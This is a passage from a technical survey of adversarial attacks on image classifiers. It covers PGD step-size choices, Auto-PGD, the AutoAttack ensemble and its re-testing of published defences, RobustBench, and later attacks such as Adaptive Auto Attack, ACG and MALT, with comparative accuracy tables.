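| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| k-winners-take-all defence | 36.32% | 36.03% | 34.19% | 32.38% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

On the first three networks, which come from adversarial training with PGD, steps of 2ε were the worst choice by one to two percentage points. On the last three, they were the best of the fixed sizes, by as much as nine points. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like those of the last three distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely does not help, and that PGD with huge steps works better because it is in effect an informed random search.

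Even a well-chosen fixed step stops making progress. In PGD runs of 1,000 iterations with steps from ε/100 to 2ε, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. Only extremely small steps kept raising it for longer, and their final loss was no higher. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

### Random and decaying steps

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a new step size for every entry at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so the average step is still a. The method needs no extra gradients. With a fixed step, an entry can alternate between the same two values. Random steps take it to a different value each time, and every new point is another chance of success because the attack stops at the first misclassification.

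They tested the method on MadryLab's public networks, with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST:

| Dataset | Steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy with random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random steps shrank from 1.12 points at 20 steps to 0.09 points at 100, or about nine images in 10,000. The table also compares random steps with the step sizes Mądry and colleagues used, and Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step made PGD stronger on CIFAR-10. The gain seems more reliable on MNIST, where every average step size they tried for the random version did better than every fixed step size in a 40-step test.

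Another remedy is to shrink the steps as the attack proceeds. The earlier loss, L = d₁ + d₂ − 4d₁², is highest at (0.125, 0.5) when neither input may exceed 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), five steps of 0.1 bring d₂ to its limit while d₁ alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. A step of 0.05 and then one of 0.025 bring d₁ to exactly 0.125, so the attack reaches the maximum in seven steps. Using steps of 0.025 throughout would reach the same point, but would take 20 steps.

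Shrinking the steps too fast limits how far the attack can move. When the step halves after every iteration, the total movement never exceeds twice the first step, so an attack that begins with ε/4 can move an entry by at most ε/2. A preset schedule is also the same for every image, so it can shorten the steps on one image while large steps are still raising the loss, and keep taking large steps on another after the attack has stalled.

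### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and halves them only when progress is poor. For a budget of N iterations, it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball with a step size η of 2ε, and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. At each later iteration, find the point z that an ordinary PGD step of size η would lead to. Then move to the point given by the formula below, and keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
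3. At each of several checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and η did not change there.
4. After halving η, continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

The move in the second step is

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

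where P is the projection. The last term is the momentum. It carries over a quarter of the previous movement, whereas Dong and colleagues added up past gradients. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the first step took an entry from −3 to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with steps of 16 would send the entry to −8. Auto-PGD moves it to 8 − 12 + 2.75 = −1.25. It can therefore visit points inside the cube even while its steps are at their largest.

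The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iteration budget N. Each later interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before it by 3% of N, but never shorter than 6% of N. Fractional checkpoints round up to the next whole iteration.

For 100 iterations, this gives checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is the longest, which gives the attack time to explore the ball with large steps, and the shorter later intervals allow more frequent halving. In the published algorithm, the check at 99 comes after the last step and has no effect, so at most seven halvings can affect the attack. They reduce the step from 2ε to ε/64, which for ε = 8/255 is a reduction from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

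At the first checkpoint, the attack halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. This test alone would miss cycles such as one where the loss rises for four steps and drops back on the fifth, because 80% of the steps raise the loss even though the attack makes no progress. The rule about the highest loss catches these cases. That rule does not apply at the first checkpoint after a halving, so the attack halves a new step size there only if too few steps raised the loss.

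The checkpoints scale with the budget, so long and short runs differ from the start. In a 1,000-iteration run, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the first 100 iterations all use a step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein found that a larger budget made the loss rise more slowly at first but eventually reach a higher value. They kept all the other constants the same for every network.

### The comparison on 43 networks

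Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six fixed-step attacks (steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum) on 43 networks with equal budgets. The table compares the networks' mean accuracy under Auto-PGD with their mean accuracy under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, which was the strongest of the six on the most networks. The last column counts the networks on which Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of the six.

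| Loss | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 |

The average improvement is between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the effect of the loss on some of these networks. It also depends on using one fixed step size throughout. If an evaluator ran all six attacks with cross-entropy and picked the strongest for each network, the mean accuracy would be 53.64%, slightly lower than under Auto-PGD, but this would take six times the computation.

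With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left accuracy 2.2 to 6.8 points higher than the best fixed-step attack did on six of 43 networks, including those of Zhang and Wang and of Zhang and Xu. The best fixed-step attack on each of these six used steps of 2ε. On the other 37 networks, Auto-PGD was never more than 0.1 points worse. With the margin and DLR losses, it was also more than a point worse only on networks where steps of 2ε worked best.

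Better step sizes would not have made cross-entropy attacks effective on these networks. On Zhang and Xu's network, even a cross-entropy attack with steps of 2ε left accuracy 25 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss did.

A smaller comparison covered six networks trained under L2 limits. Auto-PGD gave the lowest accuracy on four of them with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with DLR.

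### More iterations or more restarts

R runs of T iterations take RT gradients per image, so an evaluator with a fixed budget can choose between longer runs and more runs. Every run needs enough steps to cross the ball. Beyond that, if a run succeeds with probability p, doubling its length is better than adding a second run only if the longer run succeeds with probability above 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.3, the longer run would have to succeed more than 51% of the time.

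On MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network, one long PGD run was almost as effective as ten short ones and took half the computation. Chiang and colleagues found that one run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 45.29%, while ten runs of 20 steps reduced it to 45.21%.

Restarts help more on the MNIST network. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, one run of 500 steps left accuracy at 91.91%, while in tests by Croce and Hein, five runs of 100 steps left it at 90.75%. Both attacks use 500 gradients, but Croce and Hein's step size was about three times as large, which may explain part of the difference. With the same budget, five 100-iteration runs of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 89.40%. This is slightly below the 89.62% that MadryLab reported for 50 runs of 100-step PGD, which use ten times as many gradients.

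Restarts still help Auto-PGD, but how much depends on the network. Using five runs with cross-entropy instead of one lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and by 1.17 points on their MNIST network. The same change lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on the k-winners-take-all defence, where the gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

A very large number of restarts can make up for a less efficient attack. Qin and colleagues (2019) tested their CIFAR-10 network with a variant of PGD that took 180 runs of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradients per image, and reported an accuracy of 52.81%. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR came within 0.04 points of this with nine runs of 100 iterations. This reduction in iterations cannot be attributed to better steps alone, because the attacks may also have used different losses.

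### Checking and stretching the budget

Some evaluators vary the number of steps to see whether accuracy is still falling. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) planned PGD tests with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five restarts for a classifier with random internal states. They averaged five gradients at every step to handle the randomness, so the longest test takes up to 2,500 gradients per image. Such a sweep can reveal that an attack has too few steps. But accuracy can also stop falling because the attack has stalled below the maximum loss, as fixed-step PGD did in the 1,000-iteration runs. Repeating the sweep with another step size or with Auto-PGD helps detect this.

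Budgets also matter when researchers compare defences, because many reported improvements are no larger than the effect of a better attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a distance-based classifier to existing robust networks and reported gains of 0.4 to 5.6 points in robust accuracy, nearly all below three points. Wang attacked the original networks again with the same settings instead of relying on published figures, which removes one source of error. However, the same budget may be less adequate for the modified networks, since the new classifier's output can jump when the image changes slightly. Wang tried to compensate by running Auto-PGD on smoother substitutes and adding a gradient-free attack.

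An attack can also fit more iterations into a fixed computation budget if each iteration takes less computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying an image once. Much of this computation repeats earlier work, because the image and the network's activations change less and less between steps. In one late layer of a ResNet-18 with standard training, the relative change in activations per step fell from 47% to 12% over the first four steps. In the first layer, it was about 1% from the start.

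The Spiking-PGD attack reuses a layer's previous output whenever the layer's input has changed by less than a chosen threshold. A stored output does not depend on the current image, so its gradient would normally be zero. To avoid this, the attack passes the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had just computed the output.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD, BIM and the momentum method did with the same amount of computation, especially when that amount was small. Some of that advantage may come from how far each attack could change the image. Hou and colleagues reduced the ordinary attacks' computation by giving them fewer steps, without changing their other settings. If PGD used its usual step size of 2 brightness levels, three steps could change a pixel value by only 6 levels, less than the usual limit of 8. Spiking-PGD still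 took all 20 steps. Computation was also measured as the share of operations that the attack carries out in full, and running time may not fall by the same proportion, because a reused layer still needs its backward pass.

The savings could matter most in adversarial training. Hou and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Spiking-PGD, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0 over 200 passes through the data. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between passes 25 and 50, when the attack was reusing many outputs, but recovered as the threshold fell. The network's best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those from ordinary PGD training, and its training used less than 30% of the computation.

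## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences in 2020

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size, but it can still fail when a network's gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of it with two attacks that search in other ways. They called the ensemble AutoAttack, fixed all its settings in advance, and used it in 2020 to re-test more than 50 published networks. Nearly all of them had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

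### Four attacks with fixed budgets

AutoAttack consists of:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 iterations
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also run for 100 iterations on each of nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, run once with 5,000 queries

The nine classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries.

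FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a ball of fixed size. FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε. At each iteration, it treats the decision boundary between the true class and the target class as flat. Suppose the target's logit is m below the true logit, and g is the gradient of the difference between them. Ignoring the pixel limits, the L-infinity distance to the flat boundary is m divided by the L1 norm of g. With m = 2 and g = (3, −1, 0.5), it is 2/4.5, or about 0.44. Multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies m and g by ten and leaves the distance unchanged, so large logits do not disrupt FAB as they do attacks that use cross-entropy.

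Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it improves the loss. It does not use gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making them useless. The squares shrink on a schedule designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops after 5,000.

Croce and Hein wanted this variety because each of the four attacks fails badly on some network. They compared each attack with the best of the four on the same network. The largest gap in accuracy was 12 percentage points for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, 59 for FAB and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. They report 70 for Square Attack, but the gap was larger on one of their additional networks, tested at ε = 0.02, where Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left 0.01%.

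AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks can run in sequence, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed on, which saves computation without affecting the result.

### The results for 49 deterministic networks

The main test covered 49 networks without random components, 43 of them trained to resist L-infinity attacks and six to resist L2 attacks. Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others with the published code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. The exception was the network of Qin and colleagues, whose own attack, with 180 restarts, gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

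Some of the original papers reported accuracy on only part of the test set. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error could explain some of the smaller differences but not the large ones.

The results depended heavily on the attack. Used alone, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR gave a lower accuracy than the published figure on 45 of the 49 networks, and FAB did so on 39. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did so on only 21, even though it had better step sizes than ordinary PGD. Square Attack did so on 17, including all nine MNIST networks.

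The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. Among 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the two with the highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, dropped to 17th and 22nd place. Sixteen networks had published figures above the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but only nine stayed ahead of it under AutoAttack. The most robust networks all used variations of adversarial training.

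Three CIFAR-10 networks illustrate how differently the attacks could behave:

| | Carmon and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.69% | 92.82% | 79.28% |
| Published robust accuracy | 62.5% | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 69.62% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 59.54% | 29.73% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 60.12% | 29.10% | 79.28% |
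| Square Attack | 66.63% | 66.77% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% | 26.93% | 18.50% |

On Carmon and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks gave similar results, and Square Attack was weaker than all three. Together, the four attacks broke only one more image in 10,000 than targeted Auto-PGD did alone.

Wang and Zhang trained their network with bilateral adversarial training, a fast method. Running a gradient-free attack, a common check, would not have cast doubt on its published accuracy, because accuracy under Square Attack was almost exactly the same. Accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was even higher. Only the two attacks that targeted each wrong class separately showed that the published figure was too high. These two attacks succeeded on partly different images, so the combined accuracy was about two points lower than the accuracy under FAB alone.

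On Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, FAB failed on every image, and AutoAttack as a whole overestimated the network's robustness. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein had to adapt AutoAttack for networks that can give different answers to the same image. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step and used untargeted losses. Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations, and ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. They left FAB out of the ensemble because it stops at or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change can undo the attack. For each image they kept the adversarial example that fooled the network most often in five tries.

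Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine evaluations of defences from three papers. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. For one defence, which cleans up images by matrix estimation and uses adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. The comparison is less exact for the energy-based classifiers of Grathwohl and colleagues, which account for six of the nine evaluations. Their paper gave its results as plots, so Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the published figures from tables in a later version.

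### What the 2017 networks show about universality

Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that attacks based on gradients would not find significantly better maxima than PGD. AutoAttack included their public CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 90.57% |
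| FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy by three percentage points, but this is weak evidence against the conjecture. The published figure of 47.04% matches what Chiang and colleagues got with only 20 steps of PGD, and 100 steps had already lowered it to 45.29%. MultiTargeted had reached 44.03% in 2019. A better loss and more computation therefore account for the entire drop, and a different kind of search isn't needed to explain it. Croce and colleagues note that the best attack on this network was 0.03 points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third.

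The MNIST result is more of a challenge, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of the nine MNIST networks in the re-test. On the ninth, it tied with targeted DLR at 0%. These results prove that Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples inside the ball, but not that first-order attacks in general would miss them, because a run with a fixed number of iterations, restarts and losses is only one such attack. Gowal and colleagues' carefully tuned PGD attack had reached 88.21% on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, slightly lower than Square Attack's result.

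The conjecture therefore survives if the attacker may tune PGD and restart it many times, but it looks weaker as practical advice. The published 89.62% came from 50 PGD runs of 100 steps, or 5,000 gradients per image. Square Attack did about one point better with 5,000 queries, each of which takes less computation than a gradient because it needs no backward pass. Mądry and colleagues expected such networks to be even safer from gradient-free attackers. That expectation had already failed on MNIST under an L2 limit, and here it also failed under the L-infinity limit used in training.

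### RobustBench

Later in 2020, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, their public leaderboard. They run it themselves on submitted networks, so the results do not depend on how well designers attacked their own defences. If another attack results in a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure too. In 2021, for example, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its designers added the MultiTargeted attack.

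RobustBench accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. The ranking therefore compares defences that AutoAttack can usually evaluate well, and a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak.

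Habibi and colleagues still describe AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool in a paper from September 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the leaderboards in July 2026 and found these leaders:

| Leaderboard | Networks listed | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
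| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes the internal features of a trained network sparser. Under the same attack, the CIFAR-10 leader for the L-infinity limit has a robust accuracy 31 percentage points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. The leaders are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

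The newest network on any of these leaderboards dates from 2024, so the leaderboards may not reflect the best results since then. In 2026 Wang reported 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for a network with a distance-based classifier, slightly above the leader. The two figures are not directly comparable because Wang used a custom test that attacks smoother substitutes for the network. Wang warns that a naive evaluation with standard gradient attacks would make this design look more robust than it is.

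### Objections to AutoAttack as a standard

AutoAttack may be too strong for comparing networks with standard training, because a strong attack can reduce their accuracy too much to rank them. Even 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to almost zero on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with standard training.

However, the low scores depend on the size of ε as well as on the attack. To distinguish between ordinary networks, an evaluator can reduce ε and keep the strong attack. A weak attack would also spread the scores out, but it might give networks higher scores for hiding their gradients, as FGSM did with Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network. In practice, the choice may matter little. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used FGSM and PGD to measure the robustness of 326 ImageNet classifiers, many of them undefended, and found that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.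 The objection also applies less to RobustBench, which mainly ranks networks trained to be robust.

Besides its objection to the 8/255 limit, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution increases. If so, rankings based on CIFAR-10's small images may not carry over to larger ones. Croce and colleagues themselves regard robustness within the usual limits as necessary but not sufficient for safe real-world use.

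Others object that a fixed test covers too little. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by a single independent researcher, lists the reliability of fixed attack suites as an open dispute because new attacks can change how models rank. Much of the evidence it cites concerns other types of perturbation, such as spatial changes to an image. This evidence shows that robustness under one norm may not extend to other threats, but it does not show that AutoAttack searches poorly within its own norm ball.

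Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as the "minimal test" for any new defence. Because the test is public and its settings are fixed, researchers can fit their defences to it, intentionally or not, so RobustBench also invites outside evaluations with attacks tailored to each defence. Since the experience with Xiao and colleagues' network, AutoAttack has issued a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks, though this cannot catch a defence that defeats all four attacks.

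## Attacks stronger or cheaper than Auto-PGD, 2020 to 2026

On some networks, AutoAttack's other three attacks find almost no adversarial examples that targeted Auto-PGD misses. Researchers have since tried to find more adversarial examples, or use less computation, by changing where the attack starts, which direction it steps, which wrong class it targets, or which solver it uses. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the best of these attacks give a robust accuracy at most about a tenth of a percentage point lower than AutoAttack's, so their main benefit is saving time.

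### Starting points that differ in their outputs

In 2020 Tashiro and colleagues proposed output-diversified initialisation, which spreads the starting points by their logits instead of their pixel values. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, describe it as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the ball, as in PGD.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, and form the weighted sum of the logits, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …
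3. Take a few sign steps of size ε that raise this sum, projecting after each one.
4. Run the ordinary attack from there.

If the true class has a weight of −0.7 and another class has a weight of 0.9, the starting point moves away from the true class and towards the other one. The next restart draws new weights and may move towards a different class.

Liu and colleagues compared PGD with and without these starts, using the margin loss and four restarts of 25 iterations. The starts added only two iterations per restart. They lowered accuracy under attack by roughly 0.3 to 2 percentage points on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and from 66.72% to 49.35% on the network of Zhang and Xu, on which cross-entropy attacks had also failed badly.

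### Adaptive starts and discarded images

Liu and colleagues then examined which random weights led to successful attacks on 11 networks. The successful weights were not centred on zero, and their bias differed between networks. On some networks, the successful starts tended to raise the true class's logit, which should make the attack harder. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking there. Their own method, Adaptive Auto Attack, learns the bias during the evaluation:

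1. In the first run, use random weights and record those that led to a successful attack.
2. Add up the recorded weights for each class and keep only the sign of each total.
3. In later runs, draw the true class's weight mostly from the side of zero that its sign indicates. Give one other class, chosen at random, a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its sign, and draw the rest at random.
4. Before each restart, rank the images by their margin loss and stop attacking those with the lowest values. The share discarded grows by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%.
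5. Attack the remaining images for longer, with 25 iterations in the first run and five more in each later one, up to 50.

Discarded images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The method saves computation because images with a low loss after many iterations are seldom misclassified later, while images near the decision boundary may need only a few more steps.

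Adaptive Auto Attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 47 networks tested (35 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100), by about 0.1 percentage points on average. Across all the networks, it used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. On Carmon and colleagues' network, for example, it reduced accuracy to 59.42% with an average of 201 gradients per test image, while AutoAttack reduced it to 59.53% with 1,170.

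Adaptive Auto Attack's largest gains over AutoAttack, 0.39 and 0.46 percentage points, came on a network from Atzmon and colleagues and on a regularised one whose accuracy AutoAttack had already reduced to 1.35%. The reduction in gradient computations was smallest on networks that hinder gradient attacks, such as Zhang and Wang's, where Adaptive Auto Attack needed about two-thirds as many as AutoAttack.

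The starting direction also matters most on such networks. With 150 iterations per image, accuracy on Zhang and Xu's network was 40.01% with adaptive starts, 42.52% with random weights and 55.47% when Liu and colleagues reversed the adaptive weights. On seven ordinary networks, adaptive starts lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points more than random weights did.

Once an attack has good starting points and discards images it is unlikely to succeed on, its other details matter little. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after 500 iterations was 60.77% under BIM, 60.65% under PGD and 59.74% under PGD with output-diversified starts. With Liu and colleagues' methods for choosing starting points and discarding images, accuracy fell to 59.50% or 59.51% under all three. Their method also won a 2021 white-box attack competition with 1,681 teams.

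### Conjugate directions

Auto-PGD always carries over a quarter of its previous movement. The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), from Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, instead uses the last two gradients to calculate how much of the previous direction to keep. If g_k is the gradient at the current image and s_k is the search direction, each iteration computes

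y = g_{k−1} − g_k

β = −(g_k · y) / (s_{k−1} · y)

s_k = g_k + β · s_{k−1}

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + η · sign(s_k) )

where P is the projection and η follows Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size. The first direction is the gradient itself, and β is set to 0 if its denominator is 0.

Suppose the first gradient is (3, 1) and the next is (−1, 2). Then y is (4, −1), β is 6/11 and the new direction is about (0.64, 2.55). ACG raises both entries of the input, while a plain sign step would lower the first. When β is negative, the attack subtracts part of the old direction.

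The formula makes s_k perpendicular to y, the change in the gradient over the last step. If the loss were quadratic, moving along s_k would not change the slope in the direction of the last step, so the new step would not undo the last one's progress. But ACG takes the sign of s_k, which generally destroys this property, so the classical theory of conjugate gradients cannot explain why the attack works.

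Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with Auto-PGD on 64 robust networks from RobustBench (42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet). Both attacks used the margin loss and five runs of 100 iterations, and they took almost the same time. ACG lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD on 63 networks. The difference was 0.14 to 1.18 points on 62 of them and 6.10 points on the other, a network from Ding and colleagues. One run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three-quarters of the networks, so ACG could also save time.

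Their baseline was Auto-PGD with an untargeted loss, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues tested some of the same CIFAR-10 networks at the same limit, ε = 8/255, which allows a comparison across the two papers:

| Network | Auto-PGD, 5 × 100 iterations | ACG, 5 × 100 iterations | PGD with output-diversified starts, 4 × 25 iterations | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
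| Wu and colleagues (2020) | 60.44% | 60.30% | 60.23% | 60.04% | 59.98% |
| Sehwag and colleagues (2020) | 58.07% | 57.59% | 57.60% | 57.14% | 57.06% |
| Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 51.92% | 50.75% | 50.14% | 49.21% | 49.16% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 50.33% | 44.23% | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% |

ACG was better than Auto-PGD on all four networks but left accuracy 0.26 to 2.72 points higher than AutoAttack did. PGD with diversified starts did about as well as ACG or better, while computing roughly a fifth as many gradients. Better starting points therefore seem to have helped more than better search directions, although the two attacks also shrank their steps on different schedules.

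ACG's advantage comes largely from trying more wrong classes. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the wrong class used in the margin loss changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG, but only 1.36% under Auto-PGD. When ACG succeeded on an image that Auto-PGD had failed on, the two attacks were targeting different classes at the end of the search 96.14% of the time. Targeted Auto-PGD, which attacks each wrong class separately, should find many of the same adversarial examples.

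The switching happens mostly while the steps are large. On Ding and colleagues' network, using conjugate directions only until the step size was first halved gave the full benefit. Using them only after that point, with ordinary gradients before it, left accuracy at 49.15%, only about a percentage point lower than under Auto-PGD. One reason is that projection often brings the image back close to an earlier point after a large Auto-PGD step, whereas ACG's steps carry it further.

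A later version of ACG rescales its direction and changes its step sizes so that successive points lie further apart. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that this version outperforms ACG, particularly on ImageNet networks, which have many classes.

### Choosing the classes to attack

AutoAttack's targeted attacks pursue the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on ImageNet may not include the easiest one to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by an estimate of their distance instead. For a predicted class y and another class j, the estimate is

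(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖

The numerator is the gap the attack must close, and the denominator is the rate at which a small change to the image can close it. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10. A class with a logit of 8 and a gradient difference of length 2 is at an estimated distance of 2/2 = 1. A class with a logit of 5 and a gradient difference of length 10 is at an estimated distance of 5/10 = 0.5, so it is the better target.

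MALT computes this estimate for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and sorts them from nearest to farthest. It then runs Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss for 100 iterations on each of the nearest nine, stopping as soon as one run succeeds. For a linear classifier, the class ranked first is the one that the smallest L2 perturbation can reach. But Melamed and colleagues tested MALT under L-infinity limits, where the exact linear distance divides by the L1 norm, as in FAB.

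On a deep network, the ranking is useful only if the gradients stay roughly the same between the image and the decision boundary. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional subspace. On two robust networks, they found that the gradient changed very little along random directions but noticeably more along adversarial ones. The estimate is therefore less reliable along the adversarial directions, which the attack needs, but it only has to rank a reachable class among the first nine.

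An image that withstands MALT takes 1,000 backward and 900 forward passes, compared with 1,900 backward and 7,827 forward passes for AutoAttack. Most of the saving comes from leaving out Square Attack and FAB. In timed tests, MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100. The accuracies on some of the networks, all from the upper part of the RobustBench leaderboards at the time, were:

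| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-100 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 36.81% |

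Across the nine networks tested, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or at most three of 5,000 images on ImageNet and seven of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, where random variation between runs affected a few images, Melamed and colleagues counted only the gains from target classes outside the nine that AutoAttack tries. In two of their ImageNet examples, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

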